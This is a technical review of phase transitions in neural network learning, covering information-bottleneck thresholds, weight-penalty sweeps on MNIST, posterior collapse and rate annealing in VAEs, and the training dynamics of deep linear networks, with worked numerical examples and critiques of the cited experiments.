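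In other experiments, the estimated first threshold matched the observed one more closely. On artificial data consisting of two well-separated clouds of points with flipped labels, learning generally began at or somewhat below the estimate, as expected if the estimate is an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the estimate was 1.0483 and the lowest β with better-than-chance performance was 1.048.

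The CIFAR-10 threshold is so low, despite 20% label noise, because the noise mostly mixes similar classes. 28% of cats carry the label "dog", but only about 0.7% of labels cross between vehicles and animals. By the formula, the distinction between vehicles and animals would alone be worth learning once β reaches about 1.03.

### Later transitions

Wu and Fischer first tested the full theory on small tables of probabilities, where they could solve the IB without a network. One table had three equally likely inputs and three labels. As β rose, the optimal representation separated the third input from the other two at β = 2.07, then separated those two at 5.62. The condition G = β held at exactly these points, which correspond to remaining correlations of 0.70 and 0.42. Random tables gave similarly close matches. These tests confirm the mathematics for these cases but don't involve gradient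 descent.

In a test with trained networks, they used MNIST digits 0 to 3 and gave each digit a different amount of label noise, with 2 the least noisy, followed by 3, 0 and 1. They trained a separate network at each β with the conditional entropy bottleneck, a close relative of the variational bottleneck. As β increased, the networks began to recognise the digits in the same order, from least to most noisy.

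The order is weak evidence for the theory, because noisier classes should be harder to learn under almost any theory. The positions of the transitions are a stronger test. The algorithm predicted three transitions, and the first two closely matched the values at which the networks began to learn digits 3 and 0. Digit 1 had much noisier labels than the others, and the algorithm placed its transition much later, but the networks learned it earlier than predicted.

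The paper suggests that the early onset comes from the gap between the variational objective and the true one. Two other causes would also produce an error in this direction. First, a better representation some distance from the current one may become optimal before the predicted point. Second, each network started at β = 100 and moved gradually down to its target, so it had probably already learned digit 1 and might have kept it at a β where a network trained from scratch would not learn it.

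The CIFAR-10 experiment used 251 networks, one for each value of β from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.02, again with about 20% label noise. Both I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) showed the kinks described in the previous section, and accuracy jumped. The algorithm predicted nine transitions. It located the start of learning accurately, and its predictions fell at or near the other obvious early transitions. It predicted none between β = 1.21 and β = 1.61, where I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) rose smoothly in the trained networks. Just below β = 2, accuracy fell as β increased, and the algorithm placed a transition at each end of that range. It seems to have missed later transitions, and the paper again attributes this to the variational gap.

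The early matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Four of the nine predictions lie at or below β = 1.21, where the sweep includes about a dozen networks, so some predictions would fall close to a visible change by chance. Wu and Fischer also identified the observed transitions by eye.

The count of nine transitions also needs caution. They conjecture that a problem with C classes has at most C − 1 transitions, because each transition should separate at least one more class, which makes nine the maximum for ten classes. However, several of the predicted transitions are not obvious in the measured curves, so the experiment doesn't independently confirm the count.

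### With clean labels the transitions merge

All the successful predictions of several transitions were for data with noisy labels. If every image instead has one correct label, then any non-constant function g of the label has a matching function f of the image, where f(x) is the value of g for the correct label of x. The two functions always agree, so their correlation is 1 and the threshold is β = 1.

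With ten classes there are nine independent functions of this kind, so a constant Z becomes unstable in nine directions at once. No class can separate later, because a group that still mixes two classes has a remaining correlation of 1 and is unstable at every β above 1. Once each group contains a single class, the label no longer varies within it, so splitting it further gains nothing. All nine transitions therefore merge into the single transition at β = 1 that the previous section derived from an inequality.

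Noise produces separate transitions only if it affects some class distinctions more than others, as it did in both of Wu and Fischer's image experiments. If 20% of the labels in a balanced ten-class problem are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, all nine correlations are 0.78, so the constant Z becomes unstable in all nine directions at β = 1.65.

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) examines the case where the input fully determines the label. (The paper's β multiplies the compression term, so it equals 1/β in this report's notation.) Every finite β above 1 selects the same solution, in which Z contains the label and nothing else, so sweeping β can't reveal representations that keep only part of the label information. If the labels are slightly noisy, the optimal solutions all lie close to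 this one.

They tested this on all ten MNIST digits with clean labels and a different approximation of the IB. A sweep produced only three kinds of solution:

- a constant Z;
- ten compact clusters, one for each digit, carrying about 2.3 nats;
- with no compression penalty, a spread-out representation carrying about 8 nats.

The switch from the constant Z to the ten clusters came at β of about 2.2 instead of the predicted 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical details such as imperfect optimisation and errors in estimating I(X;Z). The difference is in the same direction as the one for zeros and ones, but much larger.

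Labels in image classification are usually clean. Most training images appear only once, with one label, so the label is a fixed function of the image within the training set, even if the person who assigned it was unsure. The same is true of artificial noise if the experimenter flips the labels once and keeps them. A network that can memorise the flipped labels could then fit them as if they were clean. In the four-digit experiment, Wu and Fischer avoided this by drawing new noisy labels for every batch of images.

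Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term, so that the network maximises

I(Y;Z) − b I(X;Z)²,

where b is the weight on compression. Under the ordinary objective, every nat about X costs the same, so if the first nat of label information is worth keeping, all of it is. With the square, each further nat costs more than the last, and the best Z stops at 1/(2b) nats or at the full label, whichever is less. They propose a similar change for the deterministic information bottleneck, a variant that charges for the entropy of Z (its total uncertainty) instead of I(X;Z), and note that other modifications are possible.

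On MNIST, the squared objective gave ten clusters at b = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. The formula allows 1 nat at b = 0.5, while the three clusters found at that value carry about 0.64 nats.

This restores a series of transitions, but their order no longer depends on the data in a useful way. In one run at b = 0.5, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared a third, while other runs at the same b grouped the digits differently. These groupings all score almost equally well because the digits are about equally common. The theory can therefore predict how much information remains, but not which digits separate first.

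### A sweep is not a training run

Each point on Wu and Fischer's curves is the end result of a separate training run with its own target β. In the CIFAR-10 runs, β fell from 100 to its target within the first 4,000 of 60,000 steps. A network with a target of 1.1 could therefore learn fine distinctions before the penalty removed them, which is almost the reverse of gaining distinctions one by one as β rises.

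The results could still predict the order of learning in an ordinary training run if training follows the ordered path described in the first section. To test this, one could train a single network at a large fixed β, record its accuracy on each class at many checkpoints, and compare the order in which it learns the classes with the order from the sweep. The four noisy digits would be a poor choice for this test because both orders would probably follow the amount of noise.

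A rare class with clean labels would be more informative. Suppose 1% of the images are twos, always correctly labelled, and the rest are zeros and ones with 20% of their labels flipped. As β rises, the twos should separate first, at β = 1, because they correlate perfectly with their label however rare they are, and the zeros and ones should separate from each other only at β = 2.78. But during training, twos are only 1% of the examples averaged in the gradient, so a network would probably learn to tell zeros from ones first.

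## Digit classifiers trained with a penalty on weight size

A variational bottleneck needs a special noisy layer. Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, vary a simpler penalty that works with any network. Their classifiers minimise

E(θ) + γ‖θ‖²,

where θ is the list of all weights and biases, E is the ordinary error, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of θ, and γ is the strength of the penalty. They call this a much cheaper analogue of the IB, with a large γ playing the part of a small β. As γ rises, their digit classifier gets worse in a series of abrupt steps, and particular digits drop out at each.

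### Depth decides whether learning starts with a jump

The idea builds on Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, who studied the onset of learning, meaning the γ below which a network can do better than one with all its weights at zero. For linear networks with squared error and one output, they proved that the type of transition depends on depth:

- With no hidden layer (ordinary linear regression), there is no critical point.
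- With one hidden layer, the transition is continuous and occurs at γ = ‖E[xy]‖. To get this number, average the product of each input with the target, then take the length of the resulting vector.
- With two or more hidden layers, the transition is discontinuous.

We can see why in the smallest possible networks, which multiply the input by one weight per layer. Suppose the target equals the input, which has variance 1. For a given product, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so we can use the same weight w in every layer. With no hidden layer, the loss is (w − 1)² + γw², and the best w is 1/(1 + γ), which never reaches zero. With one hidden layer, the loss is (w² − 1)² + 2γw², and the best w is √(1 − γ), which falls continuously to zero at γ = 1.

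With two hidden layers, the loss is (w³ − 1)² + 3γw². For any positive γ, w = 0 is a local minimum with a loss of 1, because near zero the penalty grows as w² while the error falls only as w³. A second minimum competes with it:

| γ | w at the second minimum | Output for an input of 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.397 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 1.09 |
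| 0.472 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1.125 |

The critical point is γ = 0.397, where the two minima have equal losses and the best output switches between 0.5 and 0. The nonzero minimum exists up to γ = 0.472, so a network that starts there as γ rises will stay past the critical point and then fall to zero. As γ decreases, a network at w = 0 stays there however small γ becomes, unless noise pushes it out. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

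Ziyin and Ueda also proved that the lowest attainable loss never jumps in a network of finite depth, even when the best weights do. So if the penalised loss drops suddenly during a sweep, as it does here from 1.125 to 1 at γ = 0.472, the network must have been in the worse minimum beforehand. They found the same two types of transition in networks with tanh units. The theory may not cover ReLU units, whose output is zero for negative inputs and has a sharp corner at zero.

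### The concave stretch and the critical strength

Ersoy and colleagues explain their transitions with a similar one-dimensional picture, in which a concave (downward-curving) stretch of the error separates two minima of the penalised loss. In the two-hidden-layer example, the error (w³ − 1)² is concave between w = 0 and w = 0.74. At the critical γ, the barrier between the minima peaks at w = 0.43, where the loss is 1.07.

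With many weights, the top of the barrier becomes a saddle. The Hessian is the matrix of a function's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the function's curvatures along the Hessian's eigenvectors. Adding γ‖θ‖² to the error raises every eigenvalue by 2γ. (The paper gives the increase as γ, which would be right for a penalty of ½γ‖θ‖².) The penalised loss can therefore have a saddle only where the error curves downwards by more than 2γ in at least one direction.

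A concave stretch in the error does not guarantee a jump. With one hidden layer, the error (w² − 1)² is concave for w below 0.58, yet the transition is continuous. A more reliable test is to plot the error against the penalised quantity, s = w². With one hidden layer, the error becomes (s − 1)², which curves upwards everywhere, so the best s changes smoothly with γ. With two, it becomes (s^1.5 − 1)², which is concave for s below 0.40, and the best solution jumps over that stretch.

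For the critical strength, Ersoy and colleagues give

γ = −∇E(θ)·θ / (2‖θ‖²),

where ∇E is the list of slopes of the error. They describe this as the value at which the two minima have equal losses, but it is only the condition for θ to be a stationary point. At w = 0.87 in the example, it returns 0.30, the γ at which that network was already optimal. Equal losses require

γ = (E₀ − E₁) / (‖θ₁‖² − ‖θ₀‖²),

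where 1 marks the solution with larger weights and 0 the one with smaller weights. In the example this is (1 − 0.25)/1.89 = 0.397. Using it requires both solutions, so it can't predict a jump from the near side alone.

Linear networks are simple enough to avoid this problem. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, calculate a series of transitions from the data. When the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, each singular value η of the matrix of covariances between inputs and targets measures the strength of one learnable feature. Each feature has its own critical penalty strength γ. With one hidden layer, this is γ = η. With two, the solutions with and without the feature have equal loss at γ = (η/2)^(4/3), and the solution with it disappears at γ = 3(η/4)^(4/3). In the two-layer case, features of strength 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 therefore have equal-loss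 points at 0.37, 0.18 and 0.08, so a rising penalty removes the weakest first.

### Five transitions on MNIST

The MNIST classifier had two hidden layers of 128 sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1. Ersoy and colleagues moved it towards zero weights by annealing:

1. Train a network at γ = 0.
2. Raise γ slightly and continue training from the current weights until the loss stops improving.
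3. Record the error, the penalised loss and the distance ‖θ‖ from zero, then repeat step 2.

They call this procedure Pathfinder. It can also penalise the distance from some other chosen point, which pulls the network there instead.

The error rose to 2.3 nats, the loss from giving all ten digits equal probability, with five prominent jumps along the way and smaller ones visible on closer inspection. Three networks that started from different minima produced identical curves, with jumps at the same γ and ‖θ‖. Raising the learning rate tenfold did not move the jumps.

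Ersoy and colleagues conclude that the error landscape consists of nested shells around zero, each with its own level of accuracy. The three runs are less independent than they seem, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights without changing the function or ‖θ‖. The shells also describe only the networks that training produces at each γ, because a network with random weights can have the same ‖θ‖ as an accurate one and still perform at chance.

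Some jumps removed several digits at once and others only one. All-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain why the digits disappeared so abruptly, because the error, which has no cutoff, jumped at the same places.

The theory did not predict five transitions. In a linear network, ten classes would allow up to nine, because the average images of ten classes can differ in nine independent directions.

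To examine the fourth transition, the researchers chose a point between a network just before the jump and one just after it, then used Pathfinder to pull a trained network towards that point. As the network approached, the last of the fifty Hessian eigenvalues they tracked fell below zero. The error therefore curves downwards near this boundary, as the mechanism requires. They checked only one of the five transitions.

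None of these is a direct measurement of the representation Z. Ladewig and colleagues came closer by reanalysing the weight matrices of the same networks. At strong penalties, the effective rank of the weights jumped at the transitions and was similar in every layer, consistent with the linear theory. Below a γ of about 0.02, the ranks of the layers diverged and the singular values no longer appeared suddenly. The linear theory therefore fails at weak penalties, where the network is most accurate.

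### Curvature and a different penalty

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) tested whether the transitions coincide with changes in the shape of the error surface. They trained small sigmoid networks on Gaussian data with two inputs and either one or two targets. At each γ, they calculated two measures of the surface's curvature at the network's position: the Gauss-Kronecker curvature, which multiplies the curvatures along all directions, and the Ricci scalar, which combines them in pairs.

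The number of transitions matched the number of targets, whether one or two. The error changed smoothly with one hidden layer and jumped with two, in agreement with Ziyin and Ueda. Both curvatures changed at every transition. This is weak evidence for networks with two hidden layers, because the network moves to a distant part of the surface and almost any local property would change. The results with one hidden layer are more informative because the weights move continuously. Ersoy and Wiesner caution that they measured the surface only along one path and may have missed other regimes.

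They also saw the hysteresis. When they trained a new network from random weights at each γ, the networks collapsed to the trivial solution at a lower γ than with annealing, and near the transition only some runs collapsed. Ziyin and Ueda likewise found that, with two hidden layers, small starting weights often led to the trivial solution at values of γ where larger starting weights led to a better one.

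Another experiment replaced the weight penalty with β_v times the compression term of the variational bottleneck, so a larger β_v means more compression. The network predicted the targets from a noisy Z made of two numbers. As β_v increased, the error again rose in two stages. Ersoy and Wiesner take this as evidence that the transitions come from the error landscape rather than the choice of penalty. But Gaussian data are a weak test, because the linear theory of weight penalties and the IB both give one transition for each independent direction in which inputs and targets correlate.

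### Weight size is not information

The two theories differ on MNIST, where clean labels give the information bottleneck (IB) only one critical point. Training with the weight penalty produced five prominent transitions, so these can't correspond one for one to IB critical points.

Even when both theories predict several transitions, they can put them in a different order. For example, two independent inputs might each have variance 1. The first target has standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the first input, and the second target has standard deviation 3 and a correlation of 0.5 with the second input. The covariances are 0.9 and 1.5, so in a linear network with one hidden layer, a rising γ removes the first target at 0.9 and the second at 1.5. The IB thresholds are 1 divided by the squared correlation, or 1.23 and 4, so a falling β removes the second target first. Changing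 a target's units changes its covariance with the input but not their mutual information. Ladewig and colleagues call the connection to the Gaussian IB loose and note that different matrices govern the two problems.

‖θ‖ can change without changing a network's outputs or the information its layers carry about the input. Adding 1 to all ten output biases of the digit classifier leaves every probability unchanged, but raises ‖θ‖² by 10 if the biases were zero. Halving all the weights and biases that feed a sigmoid layer changes the layer's activity Z, but the old values can be recovered exactly from the new ones, so Z carries the same information about the input X. A penalty on weight size removes some of this freedom at the optimum, because it selects the smallest weights for a given function. Ordinary training may have no penalty, and ‖θ‖ can then change for reasons unrelated to what the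 network has learned.

### From a sweep to a training run

Ersoy and colleagues describe their mechanism as a first-principles explanation of hierarchical learning in deep networks. They measured networks trained to convergence, one for each value of γ. Among the limitations, they say that further work is needed on how the path across these networks, as γ varies, relates to the path an ordinary optimiser takes.

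They also describe the digits as "learned/forgotten" at each transition, but the sweep raised γ, so it showed only forgetting. Because of hysteresis, a digit lost as γ rises may not return when γ falls, so it is risky to treat the same sweep as evidence of how digits are learned.

Ziyin and Ueda did follow training over time. They started linear networks at zero weights and added noise to gradient descent. Networks with one hidden layer stayed on a long plateau before improving quickly. With two hidden layers, the loss rose slightly before it fell, as expected if the network had to cross a barrier.

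The most direct test of the step from γ to training time is Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They held γ fixed and trained a linear network with two hidden layers on two features of similar strength. Networks that they had deliberately placed in a minimum containing only one feature stayed there for about 5,500 epochs (passes through the data), then abruptly learned the other. Those that started in the trivial minimum needed more than 10,000 epochs and learned the features one at a time. But networks with ordinary random weights learned both in about ten epochs. The existence of a trap therefore didn't cause a delay unless training began inside it. (The paper gives γ as 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a caption, so the distance from the critical values is unclear.)

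The time taken to escape the trap depended strongly on the noise in gradient descent, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with batch size. When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate over a tenfold range at a fixed batch size, the logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with batch size divided by learning rate. Under a linear relationship, if the barrier makes escape take 100 times as long, halving the learning rate raises that factor to 10,000.

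The slope of the line implied a barrier of about 0.15, but the barrier calculated from the loss was about 0.003. Escape times predicted from the calculated barrier alone would have been badly wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

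## Autoencoders whose compression penalty changes during training

In some autoencoders, the compression penalty changes on a schedule during training, so a single run can pass through several critical points. The schedule determines the step at which the penalty crosses each critical value, but the network may respond much later.

### Distortion plus β_v times rate

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input from a representation Z. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses the noisy encoder of the variational bottleneck, but its decoder reconstructs x instead of predicting a label. Each component of Z is a latent dimension. The loss is the average of

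‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ²) + β_v KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)),

where x̂ is the reconstruction, σ² is the noise variance that the decoder assumes, and r(z) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term measures distortion, and the KL term again bounds the rate from above. An ordinary VAE has β_v = 1, while a β-VAE allows other values. In their survey of rate-distortion methods, Wu and colleagues explain that a loss of this form also bounds the rate-distortion function (the lowest rate that permits a given distortion) from above.

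### When a latent dimension switches on

If the data are Gaussian and both the encoder and the decoder are linear, we can calculate the critical points by hand. Suppose the data have variance λ along some direction. If Z carries R nats about that direction, the smallest possible squared error is λe^(−2R). The direction therefore adds

λe^(−2R) / (2σ²) + β_v R

to the loss. At R = 0, a small amount of rate lowers the first term by λ/σ² per nat and raises the second by β_v per nat. Using a latent dimension for this direction therefore pays only if

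λ > β_v σ².

Beyond this threshold, the best rate is ½ ln(λ/(β_vσ²)) and the remaining error is β_vσ². For three directions with variances 4, 1 and 0.25 and a noise variance of 1, latent dimensions switch on as β_v falls through 4, 1 and 0.25:

| β_v | Rate for variance 4 (nats) | Rate for variance 1 | Rate for variance 0.25 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
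| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

All three transitions are continuous. The decoder weight for a direction is zero up to the threshold and then grows as √(λ − β_vσ²), with the same square-root kink as in the two-point compression problem.

Information theorists call this allocation reverse water-filling, with β_vσ² as the water level. Directions whose variance is below the level get no rate, and every direction whose variance is above it ends with an error equal to the level. Lowering the level gives rate to directions in order of decreasing variance. In the notation of rate-distortion theory, the level is 1/(2β), so a direction of variance 4 starts to receive rate at β = 0.125, which is also where deterministic annealing makes its first split.

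### Posterior collapse

VAEs often leave many latent dimensions unused. The encoder outputs the same distribution, r(z), for such a dimension whatever the input. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and many have attributed it to the KL term, which is smallest when Z does not depend on the input.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, found a different cause in the linear case. At β_v = 1, the VAE loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the data. They proved that using this bound adds no local minima beyond those of the exact log-probability. The collapsed solutions arise from the noise variance σ², because when it is fixed above λ, the model does better by treating variation along the corresponding direction as noise. Changing β_v also gives the same gradients as suitably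 rescaling σ² and the learning rate, so setting the noise too high has the same effect as setting the compression penalty too high.

If the network also learns σ², the threshold can move without a schedule. In the three-direction example at β_v = 1, the best σ² for a model that has learned nothing is the average variance, 1.75. Only the direction with variance 4 exceeds this. Once the model has learned that direction, the best σ² falls to the average of the remaining variances, 0.625, and the direction with variance 1 becomes worth learning. The model therefore learns directions in the same order as in the β_v sweep, even though the objective stays fixed. This is a simple case of the ordered path, but it assumes that σ² stays close to its best value as the rest of the network learns.

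### Why activation lags the threshold

Crossing a threshold makes the collapsed solution unstable, but the network takes time to leave it. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, calculated how fast it leaves. Their data have one signal direction of strength ρ plus background noise of strength η in every direction, so the variance along the signal is λ = ρ + η. They fixed the decoder noise at 1 and used each example only once. They proved that, in the limit of very many input dimensions, the random course of training follows a set of deterministic equations.

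Near the collapsed solution, the decoder weight w and the encoder weight v for the signal obey

dw/dt = λv − w

dv/dt = λw − β_vλv,

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Each weight makes the other grow, while the second term in each equation pulls it back to zero. The two effects balance at β_v = λ. Below that value, both weights grow exponentially at the rate

g = ½[√((1 + β_vλ)² + 4λ(λ − β_v)) − (1 + β_vλ)].

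This rate is zero at the threshold and small just past it. For λ = 1:

| β_v | Growth rate g | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 1,380 |
| 0.90 | 0.051 | 135 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 25 |

If β_v falls by 0.001 per unit of time and gradient noise keeps each unused weight at about 0.0001, we can find when each weight reaches 0.1 by adding up its growth after β_v crosses its threshold. The weight for the dimension with threshold 4 reaches 0.1 at β_v of about 3.76, and the one for threshold 1 at about 0.84. The one for threshold 0.25 reaches it only at about 0.01, when the penalty has almost vanished. If the schedule stopped at β_v = 0.1, this last dimension would seem never to switch on.

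The lag in β_v grows roughly as the square root of the schedule's speed. Slowing the schedule tenfold cuts the lag to about a third but roughly triples the delay in training time. The thresholds predict how many dimensions switch on. They also predict the order in which the dimensions switch on, unless two thresholds are closer together than the lags. Predicting when each dimension switches on also requires the growth rate and the starting size of the weight.

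The delay also makes the change look more sudden. In the λ = 1 example, the weight reaches 0.1 about 160 units of time after the crossing, when its best value is already 0.4. It then covers most of the remaining distance in a few dozen units. As a result, training shows a plateau followed by a rapid rise, although the best solution has only a kink as β_v varies.

Ichikawa and Hukushima observed the plateau at fixed β_v. With ρ = η = 1, where the threshold is 2, the error in recovering the signal stayed flat for longer as β_v increased towards 2, and it never fell when β_v was above 2. Simulations with 500 input dimensions matched the equations. When the model had a second latent dimension, which had no signal left to represent, the model fitted background noise whenever β_v was below η. It recovered the signal best at β_v = η, but convergence there was very slow because that is the critical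 point for the second dimension.

Their annealing experiment followed the common practice of raising β_v from 0 to 1 at the start of training. This schedule never crosses the threshold, so the experiment doesn't measure the lag. Annealing at a well-chosen speed made the model converge faster, while annealing very slowly delayed convergence. The final solution was the same as without annealing. A brief period of low β_v may help because the network leaves the collapsed solution faster. For λ = 2, the growth rate is 1.56 at β_v = 0, nearly three times the rate of 0.56 at β_v = 1.

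### Raising the allowed rate during training

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, raised the target for the rate (the KL term) during training. They wanted a disentangled representation, in which each latent dimension follows one property of the image, such as size. Their loss is the distortion plus a large multiple of |KL − C|, where C is the target in nats. The multiple was 1,000 in the full VAE, enough to keep the KL term close to C.

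In the three-direction example, all the rate first goes to the direction of variance 4. When that direction has 0.69 nats, its remaining error has fallen to 1, so the second direction becomes equally worth encoding. The third joins when the total rate reaches 2.08 nats. A steadily rising C should therefore bring in new dimensions at particular total rates.

Burgess and colleagues tested this idea on dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on a black background that vary in position, scale, shape and rotation. In a simplified model, they supplied the true values of these properties instead of an image. The model learned how much noise to add to each value and had to draw the image from the result. During a single training run, C rose from 0.5 to 25 nats:

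- Below 5 nats, the model used only horizontal and vertical position, with equal rates for each.
- Scale began to receive rate at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right size by 7.3 nats.
- Shape and rotation followed. The reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8 nats.

The researchers had argued that position should come first, because placing a shape a few pixels out of place ruins the match between pixels, but they did not calculate the 6 nats or the later onsets in advance. The experiment also separates the properties beforehand, so it shows how a network allocates rate among known properties, not how it discovers them. Because C and training time rose together, a delayed response could have shifted the onsets. Training networks at fixed values of C, such as 5 and 6 nats, would show how large any shift was.

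They then applied the schedule to a full VAE that received only images, raising C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 steps. On a coloured version of dSprites, the trained network had separate latent dimensions for position, scale, shape and rotation, and three for colour. Two others remained unused. Position had the highest rates, followed by scale, shape, rotation and colour, much as in the simplified model. But these are the rates at the end of training, so they are only indirect evidence of the order in which the dimensions came into use.

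*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls the method AnnealedVAE and gives the same rationale, that a tight limit makes the network concentrate on whichever property most reduces the reconstruction error. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) objects that hand-made schedules are hard to control and may harm disentangling on some datasets. The linear theory makes this plausible because the thresholds depend on the variances in the data, so a schedule slow enough for one dataset may pass another's thresholds too quickly.

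Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, set a target for the reconstruction error and let the optimiser adjust the tradeoff weight during training. The weight depends on the network's progress, so the time of each crossing can't be read from a schedule in advance.

### Where nonlinear networks depart from the linear thresholds

In a linear VAE, the variances of the data determine every threshold, but a nonlinear network can represent the same data with fewer dimensions. Burgess and colleagues trained VAEs on images of a single blurred spot that varied only in position. A linear decoder needs many dimensions to draw a spot anywhere in the image, because moving the spot changes the pixels nonlinearly. Their nonlinear VAE used two dimensions at β_v = 150 and four at β_v = 1. The stronger penalty still led to fewer dimensions, but the pixel variances alone would not have predicted how many.

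Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of noise variance on deep VAEs. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. The networks had 200 latent dimensions for MNIST digits and 500 for CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. With σ² fixed throughout training, the average percentages over five runs were:

| Fixed σ² | Collapsed on MNIST | Collapsed on CelebA |
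|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 1 | 27% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% |

The MNIST results match the linear VAE prediction that lower noise brings more dimensions into use. On CelebA, however, lowering σ² from 1 to 0.1 increased collapse from 3% to 33%, which can't happen at the optimum of a linear VAE.

The starting value of σ² also affected how many dimensions collapsed. When the MNIST networks learned σ², those starting at σ² = 1 and σ² = 0.01 ended with almost the same noise, 1.18 and 1.19, but 48% of the dimensions had collapsed in the first group and only 23% in the second. Linear theory predicts no such difference. Lucas and colleagues suggest that deep VAEs have local optima in which dimensions remain collapsed. The effect of training history has limits, since they also found that after the usual annealing of β_v from 0 to 1, dimensions typically collapsed again once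 training continued at β_v = 1.

The transitions may also be of a different kind. Rezende and Viola analysed β-VAEs with very flexible decoders, for which the best reconstruction at any z is a weighted average of training examples. As β_v increased, neighbouring reconstructions merged, much as code points merge when deterministic annealing runs in reverse. Rezende and Viola compare these changes to first-order (discontinuous) transitions, but say the connection needs further analysis. They propose testing for transitions by finding where the reconstruction error curves sharply as a function of β_v, but a continuous transition can also pass this test. In the linear example, the slope of the total error against β_v drops from 2 to 1 at β_v = 1, although the error doesn't jump. These transitions also occur as β_v varies, not during training.

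More recently, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* that a measure of performance can improve smoothly as the allowed rate increases. They trained β-VAEs on 50,000 images containing between 1 and 50 black squares, using 14 target rates from 50 to 5,000 nats, and then trained a linear probe to estimate the number of squares from Z. As the target rate increased, the average error followed a power law that levelled off above zero, and it was 1.7 squares at 5,000 nats. Networks with low target rates systematically underestimated large numbers.

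This doesn't rule out thresholds for individual latent dimensions. The lowest target, 50 nats, is twice the highest that Burgess and colleagues used on dSprites, so the results would not show any transitions at lower rates. The probe also combines information from all the dimensions, so it can hide the point at which a single one becomes active. A better test would measure each dimension's KL term at closely spaced targets, starting near zero.

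## Deep linear networks, where jumps and critical points can both be calculated

A linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. Adding layers still changes how it learns, and its loss can plateau and drop suddenly during training. For Gaussian data, we can calculate both when these drops occur and where the critical points of the information bottleneck (IB) lie. The objective stays fixed during training, unlike in the annealed autoencoders, so we can use these networks to test whether training follows the ordered path, in which a network learns features in the order they become worth keeping as β rises.

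### The Gaussian information bottleneck

Suppose the input x and the target y are single Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, showed that the best representation is a scaled copy of the input plus noise. If x has variance 1, we can write it as Z = αx + noise, where the noise also has variance 1 and α is the only number left to choose. The two information terms are

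I(X;Z) = ½ ln(1 + α²)

I(Y;Z) = ½ ln[(1 + α²) / (1 + α²(1 − ρ²))].

The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance of x that remains once y is known. For small α, the terms are about α²/2 and ρ²α²/2, so the IB objective changes by

(α²/2)(1 − βρ²).

A small α therefore starts to pay at

β = 1/ρ².

This is the threshold that Wu and Fischer derived for image classifiers, with an ordinary correlation in place of the maximal correlation. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) gives the best α² above the threshold as (βρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²). The transition is continuous, with the same square-root growth as in a linear autoencoder.

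With many inputs and targets, we first find the weighted sum of inputs and the weighted sum of targets that correlate most strongly. We then find the next most correlated pair among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each pair has its own ρ and critical point. For correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the critical points are β = 1.23 and β = 4. At β = 2, the best Z carries 0.73 nats about the first pair's input and nothing about the second's. At β = 8, it carries 1.70 nats about the first and 0.42 about the second. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that the number of dimensions in use jumps at each critical point, while both information terms change continuously.

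### How a two-layer linear network learns

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the training of a linear network with one hidden layer. (It has two layers of weights.) In the smallest case, the first weight a multiplies the input, the second weight b multiplies the result, and the output is abx. Let v be the variance of x and c its covariance with y, which is the correlation times both standard deviations. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with small steps, follows

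τ da/dt = b(c − vab)

τ db/dt = a(c − vab),

where t counts steps and τ is 1 divided by the step size. Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly when both are small. If they start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(c − vu).

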